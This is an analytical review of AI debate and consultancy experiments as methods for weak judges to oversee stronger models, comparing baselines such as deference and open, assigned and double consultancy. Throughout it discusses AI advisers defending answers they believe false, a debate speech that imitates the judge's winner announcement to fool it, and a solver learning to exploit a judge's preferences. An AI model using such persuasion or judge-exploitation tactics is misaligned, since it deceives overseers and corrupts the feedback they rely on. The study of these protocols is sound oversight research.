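### How often the expert was right

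The filter also shows how accurate the expert was. Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of hidden-source questions, 84% of visible text questions and 71% of image questions. An overseer who deferred to the expert would get the same scores. Kenton and colleagues don't use deference as a baseline, but their other results allow a rough comparison with debate.

On the hidden-source tasks, Pro 1.5 also scored 88% as a judge with the article. Every judge did better with the article than with debate, and the weaker judges are unlikely to have read it more accurately than Pro 1.5. Debate therefore almost certainly scored below deference with all four judges.

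Debate also did not clearly beat deference on the other two kinds of task. On the visible text tasks, deference scored 84%, which is Pro 1.5's accuracy when answering alone, and debate made Pro 1.5 less accurate. The weaker models were generally worse judges, so they probably did not reach 84% either. On the image task, deference scored 71%, and the difference between debate and deference was not significant.

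Open consultancy came close to deference for a simple reason. Judges nearly always agreed with the consultant, and Kenton and colleagues describe them as equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. Suppose the consultant is right with probability p, and the judge accepts its answer with the same probability w in both cases. Then

open consultancy = pw + (1 − p)(1 − w) = p − (1 − w)(2p − 1)

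If the consultant is right 88% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its answers, with objections unrelated to the consultant's errors, the judge scores 84.2%. This is a little below the 88% it would score by always deferring, because most of the answers it rejects are correct.

### More errors caught, but a lower score

Kenton and colleagues also split the results by whether the expert's own answer was correct. Judges were somewhat more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate when the expert was right, but much more accurate in open debate when the expert was wrong and the opposing debater argued for the correct answer. The researchers regard noticing the expert's errors as perhaps the most important thing a weak judge can do in training.

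Open consultancy could still score higher overall because the expert made few errors. Debate raises the total score only if

(1 − p) × (increase in accuracy when the expert is wrong) > p × (decrease in accuracy when the expert is right)

The table shows what this requires for each kind of task. The error counts are estimates based on the 128 questions per task, and the last column is p/(1 − p).

| Kind of task | Expert right | Questions the expert got wrong | Points debate must gain on wrong answers for each point it loses on correct ones |
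|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | 88% | about 46 of 384 | 7.3 |
| Visible text | 84% | about 102 of 640 | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | about 37 of 128 | 2.4 |

In an invented example for the hidden-source tasks, judges in consultancy are right 97% of the time when the expert is right and 10% of the time when the expert is wrong. With debate, these figures are 88% and 50%. Judges catch five times as many errors, but their total score falls from 86.6% to 83.4% because they also reject more correct answers.

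Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how an overseer uses the verdicts. If the aim is to answer as many questions correctly as possible, the lower total is worse. If the verdicts are rewards for training, where wrong approvals may do more harm than wrong rejections, debate could be preferable despite the lower score. Rejecting a correct answer still does harm, because it pushes the model away from the truth when the alternative answer gets the reward.

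The small number of errors also limits how precisely the experiment can measure debate's advantage at catching them. With 46 hidden-source questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The advantage Kenton and colleagues report is still large enough to see in their charts, but the trade-off on a single task would be hard to estimate precisely.

### Roger's criticism and the correction

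The first published figures for open consultancy were wrong. Roger noticed the problem when he compared the charts for the open protocols with those for direct answering, and he pointed it out in a comment on the researchers' online post about the study. The researchers understood him to mean that weak judges would have scored higher if they had simply trusted the consultant.

A gap of that kind is possible because a judge can reject good advice, but the judge's rate of agreement with the consultant limits its size. If a judge accepts the consultant's answer on a fraction w of questions, their scores differ by at most 1 − w. For example, a judge who agrees 95% of the time with a consultant who is right 88% of the time must score between 83% and 93%. An open-consultancy score outside that range would suggest a mistake in the data.

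Roger's comment prompted the researchers to check their code, and they found a bug. To decide which consultancies to keep, the program had used the direct answer of the weak judge when it should have used the answer of the consultant's own model. The figures therefore showed a consultant defending whatever the judge model would have answered. If a judge who would be right 65% of the time alone agreed with every such consultant, its score would be 65%, even if the expert's own answers were right 84% of the time. (The 65% is invented.)

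After the correction, open consultancy with weak judges scored about as well as the strong model answering directly, and better than open debate. Judges also agreed slightly more often with the protagonist in open debate. Debate's accuracy did not change, because the bug had made debate look better by lowering consultancy's score.

When Pro 1.5 was the judge, the bug could make little difference, because the judge and the consultant were the same model. The paper's wording reflects this. In an earlier version, Kenton and colleagues wrote that open debate and open consultancy were roughly equally accurate on visible and image tasks. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, they limit that statement to their strongest judge and add that weaker judges were less accurate in debate. They also give the expert's accuracy on each kind of task, so readers can now compare the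 judges with deference themselves. In both versions, they report that judges in debate are much better at catching the expert's errors.

### What filtered transcripts can't show

The consultants in these transcripts argued for an answer assigned in their prompt, not one they had chosen, under instructions that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. The filter then kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given. This simulates an adviser who argues for what it believes. That is a reasonable model of an honest adviser, but it leaves out the kind Roger was worried about, who might knowingly defend a falsehood because the judge will find it more convincing.

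Filtering also makes it hard to explain why judges did worse against wrong consultants in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to harder questions. The open sessions were selected from the assigned ones, so freedom to choose an answer can't have changed how the consultant argued. But the model may argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it believes than for one it would reject, and filtering can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the question.

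Roger was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken. He saw the protocol as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, so he did not expect it to catch the model's errors. He still wanted to know whether a consultant trained to persuade would stay honest, but the data could not show this because Kenton and colleagues had only prompted their experts rather than training them.

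The researchers scored the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's choice, which Roger had proposed, because they were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive during training. Roger agreed that the accuracy of trusting an honest consultant would not be informative about training, and that their figures reflected it more closely, though not exactly.

He most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to choose its side and be as convincing as possible, then checks whether it starts defending answers it believes are wrong. A stricter version would add a small reward for bad behaviour, because a consultant might stay honest by luck if nothing rewarded it for doing otherwise. Staying honest despite the reward would require a strong incentive to tell the truth. He also suggested an easier test without training, in which a model writes eight arguments for each answer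 and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. But this would give the consultant perfect knowledge of the judge's reactions, which he thought current models lacked.

The researchers wanted to try a fully open debate, in which both debaters choose their answers and may agree. In the open debate they had measured, the opponent had to attack the protagonist even when the protagonist was right, which may partly explain why judges rejected more correct answers. Judges might make fewer of those mistakes if both debaters could defend the same answer, but two copies of one model could also agree on the same error, and neither would point it out.

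## Trained debaters against two consultants who cannot answer each other

In September 2024, two months after the Google DeepMind comparison, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University published *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained one small model to win debates and another to persuade the judge as a lone consultant. They also introduced double consultancy, in which two consultants argue opposite sides to the judge but cannot respond to each other.

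The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after double consultancy and 68% after assigned consultancy. Most of debate's gain over assigned consultancy, the usual baseline, therefore came from giving the judge both sides. Arnesen and colleagues also stress that the judge became more accurate as the debaters trained but not as the consultants trained.

### Training the experts

The task was again to answer hard questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In a debate, both sides wrote opening speeches at the same time, then each wrote a second speech after reading the other's opening. A consultant also gave two speeches, but the second could only add to the first. The judge could not ask questions, so this assigned consultancy is a weaker baseline than the one in the 2023 New York University study.

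Both experts started as a long-text version of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate about 2,500 speeches from the transcripts of the two earlier studies, most of them by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people.

Next, the models practised on their own. Each time the model in training spoke, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns produced four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side, averaged over the transcripts that contained the speech, regardless of which answer was correct.

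Training then made the better speech in each pair more likely, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO uses only the fact that one output beat another. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

target = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and γ was 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants. If the judge ended up 80% confident after one debate speech and 60% after the other, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If the judge ended up 61% and 60% confident, the target is about 0.52, so training barely distinguishes the two speeches.

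Both models became more persuasive. In a tournament between versions saved at different stages, the debater's estimated win rate rose from 31% to 67%. The consultant convinced the judge 36% of the time before this second phase of training and about half the time after it.

### Retraining the judge

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Its ordinary version agreed too readily, siding with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained.

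That habit limits the score a judge can reach. Out of 100 consultants, 50 argue for the wrong answer, and a judge who agrees with 72 of the 100 rejects only 28. Even if every rejection is correct, the judge scores 50 + 28 = 78%. Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits its score to below 60%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called that judge "way too exploitable by consultancy". Debate has no such limit, because a judge who agrees with one debater has to reject the other. Some of debate's 22-point gain over consultancy in that experiment may therefore come more from the judge's habit of agreeing with consultants than from anything an opposing debater said.

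To get a tougher baseline, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to reproduce human judges' verdicts and stated confidence, using 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the earlier studies. Although roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong, training on them lowered the model's confidence and made that confidence a much better guide to its accuracy.

Two months earlier, *NYU Debate Training Update* (Arnesen, posting as samarnesen, 2024) had described a pilot in which similar retraining raised the judge's accuracy on debates from 69% to 74%. Ending a dishonest speech with a line that imitated the judge's own announcement of a winner raised the original judge's error rate by 10 points but had no effect on the retrained judge.

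In the main experiment, the new judge at first agreed with consultants too rarely, siding with only 36% of those that had not yet done the self-play training. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the judge had been trained on transcripts from more skilled consultants. By the same reasoning as before, 36% agreement allows a score of up to 86%, a higher ceiling than with the original judge.

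### From one consultant to two

Each of the four protocols in the table adds something to the one above it. The accuracies are averages over versions of the experts from all stages of training. The paper calls assigned consultancy "single consultancy".

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | +4 |
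| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% | +3 |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with second speeches written after reading the opponent's opening | 77% | +2 |

Ensembled consultancy is meant to cancel out a judge's general tendency to agree or disagree. Let a be the judge's confidence in answer A after hearing the consultant for A, and b the confidence in answer B after hearing the consultant for B. The averaged probability of A is

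(a + 1 − b)/2

which is above one half exactly when a is greater than b. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8. In two separate consultancies, the judge accepts both and is right once. Averaging gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the combined verdict is right. A bias that raises both figures equally makes no difference.

The four-point step probably comes from more than the removal of bias, because the combined verdict also draws on evidence for both answers. A judge might find most speeches inconclusive but occasionally see a quotation that settles the question. In assigned consultancy, the judge might not see that quotation if the consultant is defending the other answer.

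Roger's open consultancy also depends on a condition similar to a > b, so the 72% is a rough estimate of how often the truth was easier to defend for these consultants and this judge. It is rough because it comes from comparing particular speeches by a small model, whereas Roger's argument concerns the best case an expert can make for each answer.

In double consultancy, the judge can weigh the two sides directly and may notice that a quotation from one consultant undermines a claim by the other, but the consultants can't respond to each other. Debate adds rebuttal, and Arnesen and colleagues compared it with double consultancy to measure the value of that rebuttal.

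Debate's gain over assigned consultancy, the usual baseline, was 9 points. Averaging two separate verdicts accounts for 4 of them, reading both sides together for 3, and everything specific to debate for 2. With double consultancy as the baseline, the reported gain would therefore be 2 points instead of 9. Because the scores are rounded, the true gain over double consultancy could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points.

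### Questions the debater would have got wrong

Arnesen and colleagues also divided the questions by difficulty. They let the debate model, as it was before self-play, choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The table gives the judge's accuracy for each group.

| Protocol | Model chose the right answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
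| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| *Debate's gain over assigned consultancy* | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| *Debate's gain over double consultancy* | +0.3 | +3.7 |

Compared with assigned consultancy, debate helps equally on questions the model would have got right and questions it would have got wrong. Compared with double consultancy, nearly all of debate's gain comes from the questions the model would have got wrong, where a supervisor most needs help. This is promising for debate, but the test had only 433 questions, about 147 of them in the harder group, and a difference of 3.7 points on so few could easily be chance.

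The 66% also allows a comparison with deference to the model's own choices. Debate scored 11 points higher, whereas in the Google DeepMind experiment it almost certainly scored below deference on hidden-source tasks. But Llama-3-8B is much less capable than its judge, and its only advantage was being able to read the story. It had also learned to defend answers rather than choose them. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a weak judge can improve on a strong model's answers.

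### Did rebuttal add anything?

Debate differs from double consultancy in two ways. Debaters can reply to each other, and they were trained to beat an opponent, whereas the consultants in all three forms of consultancy were trained to persuade a judge who heard only them.

To separate the two, Arnesen and colleagues ran a further experiment with new models trained to give only one speech. A one-turn debate contains no replies, so it differs from a one-turn double consultancy only in how the speakers were trained. Judge accuracy was the same for both at the start of the self-play phase. From halfway through, every version of the debater led to more accurate judgments than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

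Since a second turn did not make the judge more accurate, debate's two-point advantage over double consultancy probably comes from how the debaters were trained, and rebuttal seems to have added little or nothing. The transcripts contain apparent rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdict. Elasky and colleagues later found similarly that rebuttals made verdicts neither better nor worse in code and logic.

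Rebuttal may matter more to a judge that can't work out the answer alone. In their 2026 training experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and improved the solver's accuracy. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the extra turn.

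Training against an opponent could improve a speech even when nobody can answer it. An unsupported claim may persuade a judge who hears nothing else, but it looks weak beside a speech full of quotations. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

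The consultant also seems to have learned what would persuade its particular judge. When an ordinary GPT-4o judged the same experts, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the retrained judge, while the correlation for consultants was 0.51.

### The trend and the level

The judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts (p < 0.000001). Arnesen and colleagues found no trend distinguishable from noise in any of the three forms of consultancy. They treat a rising trend as evidence that a protocol will continue to favour the truth as AI systems become more capable. If they are right, debate could be much better in the long run, even though double consultancy is within 2 points of it here.

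However, the comparison of trends is uneven because Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants only for assigned consultancy, then reused them for the ensembled and double forms. The flat trend in double consultancy therefore doesn't show what would happen if consultants were trained for that protocol.

The one-turn experiment partly fills this gap. A one-turn debater receives its reward after the judge has also read an opposing speech, which the debater never sees. A consultant training for double consultancy would learn the same way. Judge accuracy rose as these debaters improved, so the upward trend appears to require competition during training but not a chance to reply.

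The pilot used one-turn speeches from 16 versions of the expert, which differed mainly in the underlying model, the training data and the number of drafts from which the best was chosen. Accuracy rose with expert skill almost as steeply in double consultancy as in debate, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols either (p = 0.38). Double consultancy can therefore improve with more skilled experts, at least when their skill comes from something other than practice at persuading a judge with no opponent.

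The choice of baseline can also change the trend in single-adviser consultancy. The following arithmetic is not from the paper. If the score stayed at 68% while the judge's agreement with the consultant rose from 36% to 50%, the judge's accuracy with honest consultants (h) must have risen from 54% to 68%, and its accuracy with dishonest ones (d) must have fallen from 82% to 68%. The consultant became 14 points more convincing whichever answer it defended, but the two changes in accuracy cancel out in the assigned consultancy score.

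They would not cancel if the consultant usually defended the correct answer. With the 66% accuracy of the debate model's own choices, the open-consultancy formula gives

before: 0.66 × 54% + 0.34 × 82% ≈ 63.5%

after: 0.66 × 68% + 0.34 × 68% = 68%

This 4.5-point rise is about the same as debate's. It would come from the judge losing its initial distrust of an adviser who was usually right, and the consultant would be no more honest. A rising trend can therefore be as misleading as a high score when the baseline changes how often the adviser is right.

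The tiny p-value for debate's improvement should also be read with care. An improvement of four points on 433 questions is about 17 more correct verdicts. Even if training had corrected 17 verdicts and spoiled none, a simple test with one verdict per question would give a p-value of about 0.000015. The reported value is smaller, so it must use more information, such as repeated debates on the same questions. It shows that the improvement on these questions was unlikely to be noise, but not that it would continue with more capable models. The separately trained one-turn debaters are better evidence that the result can be repeated. Even so, a small model can easily help a judge who can't see the story by learning to quote more, and this source of improvement could run out.

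Competition between two answers may also be insufficient on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues showed their mathematics judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, and rewarded the one it preferred. The judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the solver learned to exploit this faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This setup differs from double consultancy because the solutions came from separate attempts by the same model and could give the same answer.

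## Human judges measured against their own first answers

A judge who answers each question before hearing from any expert can serve as their own baseline. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, let them hear a debate or question a consultant, and then asked again. Final accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after assigned consultancy. Compared with the judges' first answers, accuracy rose by about 7 points in the debates. The other 3 points arose because accuracy fell slightly in consultancy and the debate judges were more accurate to begin with.

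Recchia and colleagues also recorded first answers, and in their first study accuracy rose by 16 points. Even so, their judges ended up less accurate than the model advising them.

### Judges who already had opinions

To find judges with strong prior beliefs, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. They chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

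The 121 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. A person can't determine whether a claim like that is true from their general view of the pandemic, though that view may affect which arguments they find believable.

OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the experts. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer. Both protocols lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The experts could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation, but judges saw only what the experts wrote. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the judge answered true or false and rated their confidence both before and after it. The researchers kept 448 sessions of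 each protocol.

The June 2025 version of the study reports results on climate claims only for AI judges. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Rahman and colleagues report that human judges did 4 to 10 points better with debate than with consultancy across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably nearer 4 on climate claims.

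### What the ten points contain

The gap between two final scores can be split into three parts:

final gap = improvement in debate + loss in consultancy + debate's head start

The head start is the difference in accuracy between the two groups of first answers. The last four columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judges | Debate, first and final | Consultancy, first and final | Final gap | Improvement in debate | Loss in consultancy | Head start |
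|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 | 7.0 | −5.0 | 2.7 |

According to the abstract, the improvement was greatest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare debate with consultancy. Measured against their own first answers, both groups improved by about 7 points in debate, but the consultancy baseline differed between them. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse, which accounts for about half of their 15.2 points, and it made sceptics better. More than half of the sceptics' 4.7 points comes from the better first answers of those assigned to debate.

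The contrast between the groups is also statistically weak. The sceptics' 4.7 points were not significant (p = 0.2), and a direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was not significant either (p = 0.13).

The choice of baseline matters for AI judges too. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time. But Qwen had the largest gain from debate over consultancy of any judge in the study, 19 points, because it was right only about 52% of the time after consultancy.

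### How judges changed their minds

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of sessions in which judges changed their answers.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 165 | 173 |
| *Corrected by the end* | 74 (45%) | 79 (46%) |
| First answer right | 283 | 275 |
| *Wrong by the end* | 43 (15%) | 85 (31%) |
| Net change in right answers | +31 | −6 |

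Judges corrected their mistakes equally often under both protocols but abandoned right answers twice as often in consultancy. Consultancy's overall loss of 1.4 points amounts to six sessions out of 448, which could easily be chance. Even the mainstream judges' loss of 7.5 points is uncertain. They gave up 52 right answers and corrected 35 wrong ones, and a simple test on those changes gives p ≈ 0.09. The mainstream group was also slightly unlucky, since 119 of its 227 consultants defended the wrong answer.

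Most of the damage happened when a judge was right and the consultant argued the opposite. Judges gave up the right answer in 71 of these 140 sessions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a judge's initial belief often triggers resistance, but judges switched to the consultant's answer in 60% of the sessions where it disagreed with them.

The near-zero change in consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% with an honest consultant and fell from 61% to 37% with a dishonest one. The assignment rule weights these effects nearly equally, so they almost cancel. In the notation used earlier, h is 84% and d is 37%. Dishonest human consultants in the New York University study were much less successful at misleading judges, who were right 60% of the time.

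The two groups differed mainly when the consultant was dishonest. Mainstream judges were then right in 29% of sessions and sceptics in 47%. With an honest consultant, the figures were similar (86% and 82%). Perhaps people who distrust official advice about COVID-19 also distrust an AI that cites sources, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better. A judge who reported 50% every time would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

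### What a first answer controls for

Because the same person answers the same question twice, a first answer controls for what the judge already knew, how hard the question was, and how much their beliefs inclined them towards one side. It also provides a baseline when a researcher can't assume that judges start at 50%. These judges started at about 62%, so assuming they were guessing would have credited the experts with roughly 12 points of accuracy that the judges already had.

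Comparing judges' first and second answers doesn't separate the experts' effect from everything else that happened in between. Judges spent 11 minutes thinking about a claim they had at first judged on sight, and had to write a comment in every round. Some might have improved by doing that without an expert. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it, which would hide part of an expert's effect. A group that answered twice with only time to think in between would help separate these effects from the experts' contribution.

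Comparing judges' improvement under debate with their improvement under consultancy removes some of the problem. Both kinds of session took about the same time, so any benefit from extra thought should be similar and largely cancel out. The difference favours debate by 8.3 points overall, 14.4 for mainstream judges and 2.0 for sceptics.

That subtraction can't correct for how Rahman and colleagues chose their debate judges. All 68 people did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. People chosen this way might weigh any expert's arguments better, whether or not their first answers are more accurate. They had also practised on an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and may have learned that GPT-4o would defend false claims. Both differences favour debate. Counting only those 51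 people's consultancies would correct for the selection, and randomising the order of the protocols would correct for the practice.

### An adviser that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew little about the questions and had an adviser that was usually right. The first of their two studies was the preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 described earlier. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers arranged for the model to be right on exactly three of the four when asked directly, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

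| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants' first answers | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Participants scored 16 points higher than they had with their first answers, but 4 points lower than they would have by deferring. A before-and-after comparison alone would make this look like successful oversight.

The model's direct answer was wrong on one question per participant, and participants got 72 of those 192 questions right. But they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers, so they got fewer questions right overall than the model had. Some of the 72 were luck, because in 20 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation after getting it wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from separate replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions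 may not work on a more capable model that lies consistently.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, an arrangement similar to double consultancy. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did. Someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer would typically have ended at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. The group with arguments was also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), but that analysis was exploratory, and the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

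### Advice followed by research

The second study gave people a better chance to check the model. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on the same kinds of topics, over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

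People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. Participants seemed to do worse with the list in the first of two waves, but not in the second, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

The study also included a comparison that Rahman and colleagues lacked. Ten people answered the questions using web searches but no AI advice, and scored 73% on average. The other participants, who had the adviser, started close to even odds, so a before-and-after measure would show a large gain for them, even though people without the adviser did about as well. The ten were not part of the randomised experiment, and their average has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the advice could still have helped modestly.

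Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with the adviser, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this small group, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. The advice seems to have moved scores towards its own accuracy of 75%, raising some and lowering others.

Recchia and colleagues asked participants for probabilities before they saw the model's answer, after they saw it, and again after they researched the question. These three measurements separate the effect of the advice from that of the research, which two can't do. After doing the research, participants had become more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.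 For example, a participant might verify one true statement in a wrong answer and then trust the whole answer more.

### The criticism of assigned consultancy

Recchia and colleagues point out that some baselines encourage automation bias, the habit of assuming a machine is right and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Assigned consultancy penalises that habit heavily. They accept the statistical reason for including equal numbers of cases with a right and a wrong adviser, but object that this design can't show what happens when judges know the answer a generally reliable model really gave.

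Recchia and colleagues expect that someone checking whether a powerful model is trustworthy will usually know or be able to guess what the model claims, and will have reasons to believe it. They call this an "implicit consultancy effect", and it could influence a judge before a debate begins. They recommend testing protocols on judges who have already seen the model's answer, and considering open consultancy as a baseline.

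The same concern led Recchia and colleagues to re-examine the 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and unaided people. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. The pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

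A rough calculation shows that it could have been enough. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, the unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they accepted the chatbot's answer on the other 57%, and it was right on those as often as it was overall, also 57.2%:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

Bowman and colleagues reported 75.4%. The close match may be a coincidence, since a model is probably less accurate on questions that people can't answer. But the gain doesn't require skill at spotting the model's errors, and it would shrink as models became able to answer every question that people can. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the observed 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and mistakes on that dataset.

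### One finding, two baselines

Both groups found that people follow a single adviser too readily when it is wrong, and that hearing the other side reduces this. They differ on how much it matters to the total score, largely because one group's adviser was right about half the time and the other group's three quarters of the time.

The figures from Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate the effect of a more reliable consultant. If judges' accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants stayed at 84% and 37%, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% when the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant as reliable as the models in the two studies by Recchia and colleagues, it would score

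0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

which is 2 points higher than debate, instead of 10 points lower. Deference would score 75%. As with the similar estimate for the New York University study, judges might not keep the same accuracy with a more reliable adviser.

Replacing that estimate with a measurement would require an experiment in which the model chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy.

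## Debate over visible code and logic answers, with no assigned sides

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate had beaten open consultancy. The judges were language models that could see both the problem and the proposed answer, and nobody was assigned a side. Debate raised the judge's score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for two others. Part of the improvement came from a weak baseline. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the consultancy score rose and one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points. Two months later, Jiang and colleagues used debate as the baseline and reported that a cooperative protocol beat it by 12.9 points.

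### A proposer, a critic and a ladder of baselines

The stronger model in each pair plays both the proposer and the critic. The proposer writes an answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees with it. Both then write speeches simultaneously over two rounds, and the weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. If the critic says the answer is right and the judge agrees, both participants win. In the open debate that Kenton and colleagues measured, the opponent had to attack the answer even when it was right.

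The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and produce exactly the right output grid.

The researchers compared five arrangements, each of which gives the judge something different to work with.

| Arrangement | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
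| Direct answering | The problem only, which the judge must solve |
| Answer alone | The problem and the proposer's answer |
| Open consultancy | The problem, the answer and the proposer's defence of it |
| Debate, openings only | The problem, the answer and the critic's opening verdict with its reasons |
| Debate | All of the above except direct answering, with two rounds of speeches from both sides |

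Elasky and colleagues call the second arrangement "opening-only consultancy", since the answer is the consultant's whole opening. It resembles how developers already use one model to grade another's work. Open consultancy adds advocacy but, unlike assigned consultancy, doesn't force anyone to defend a wrong answer.

Direct answering is a poor baseline here because it measures a different skill. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but it labelled about 76% of another model's answers correctly without seeing any arguments. Using the 12.5% as the baseline would count the difference between solving a puzzle and checking a solution as a benefit of debate.

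### Why the score is not plain accuracy

In these experiments, between 60% and 74% of the proposers' answers were right, so plain accuracy would reward a judge who approved everything. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead, which scores each of the judge's two labels separately. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the answers deserving that label that receive it. Then

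F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always agrees has an accuracy of 60.8%. For the label "correct", its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.756. It never uses the label "incorrect", so its F1 for that label is 0, and its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.378.

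Julian Michael objected in a comment on the researchers' online post that macro-F1 might favour debate even if judges learned nothing from it. A judge who uses the two labels about equally often scores higher, even when choosing at random. If half the answers are correct, a judge who approves at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who approves at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Judges approve more often in consultancy, which could lower their scores there relative to debate.

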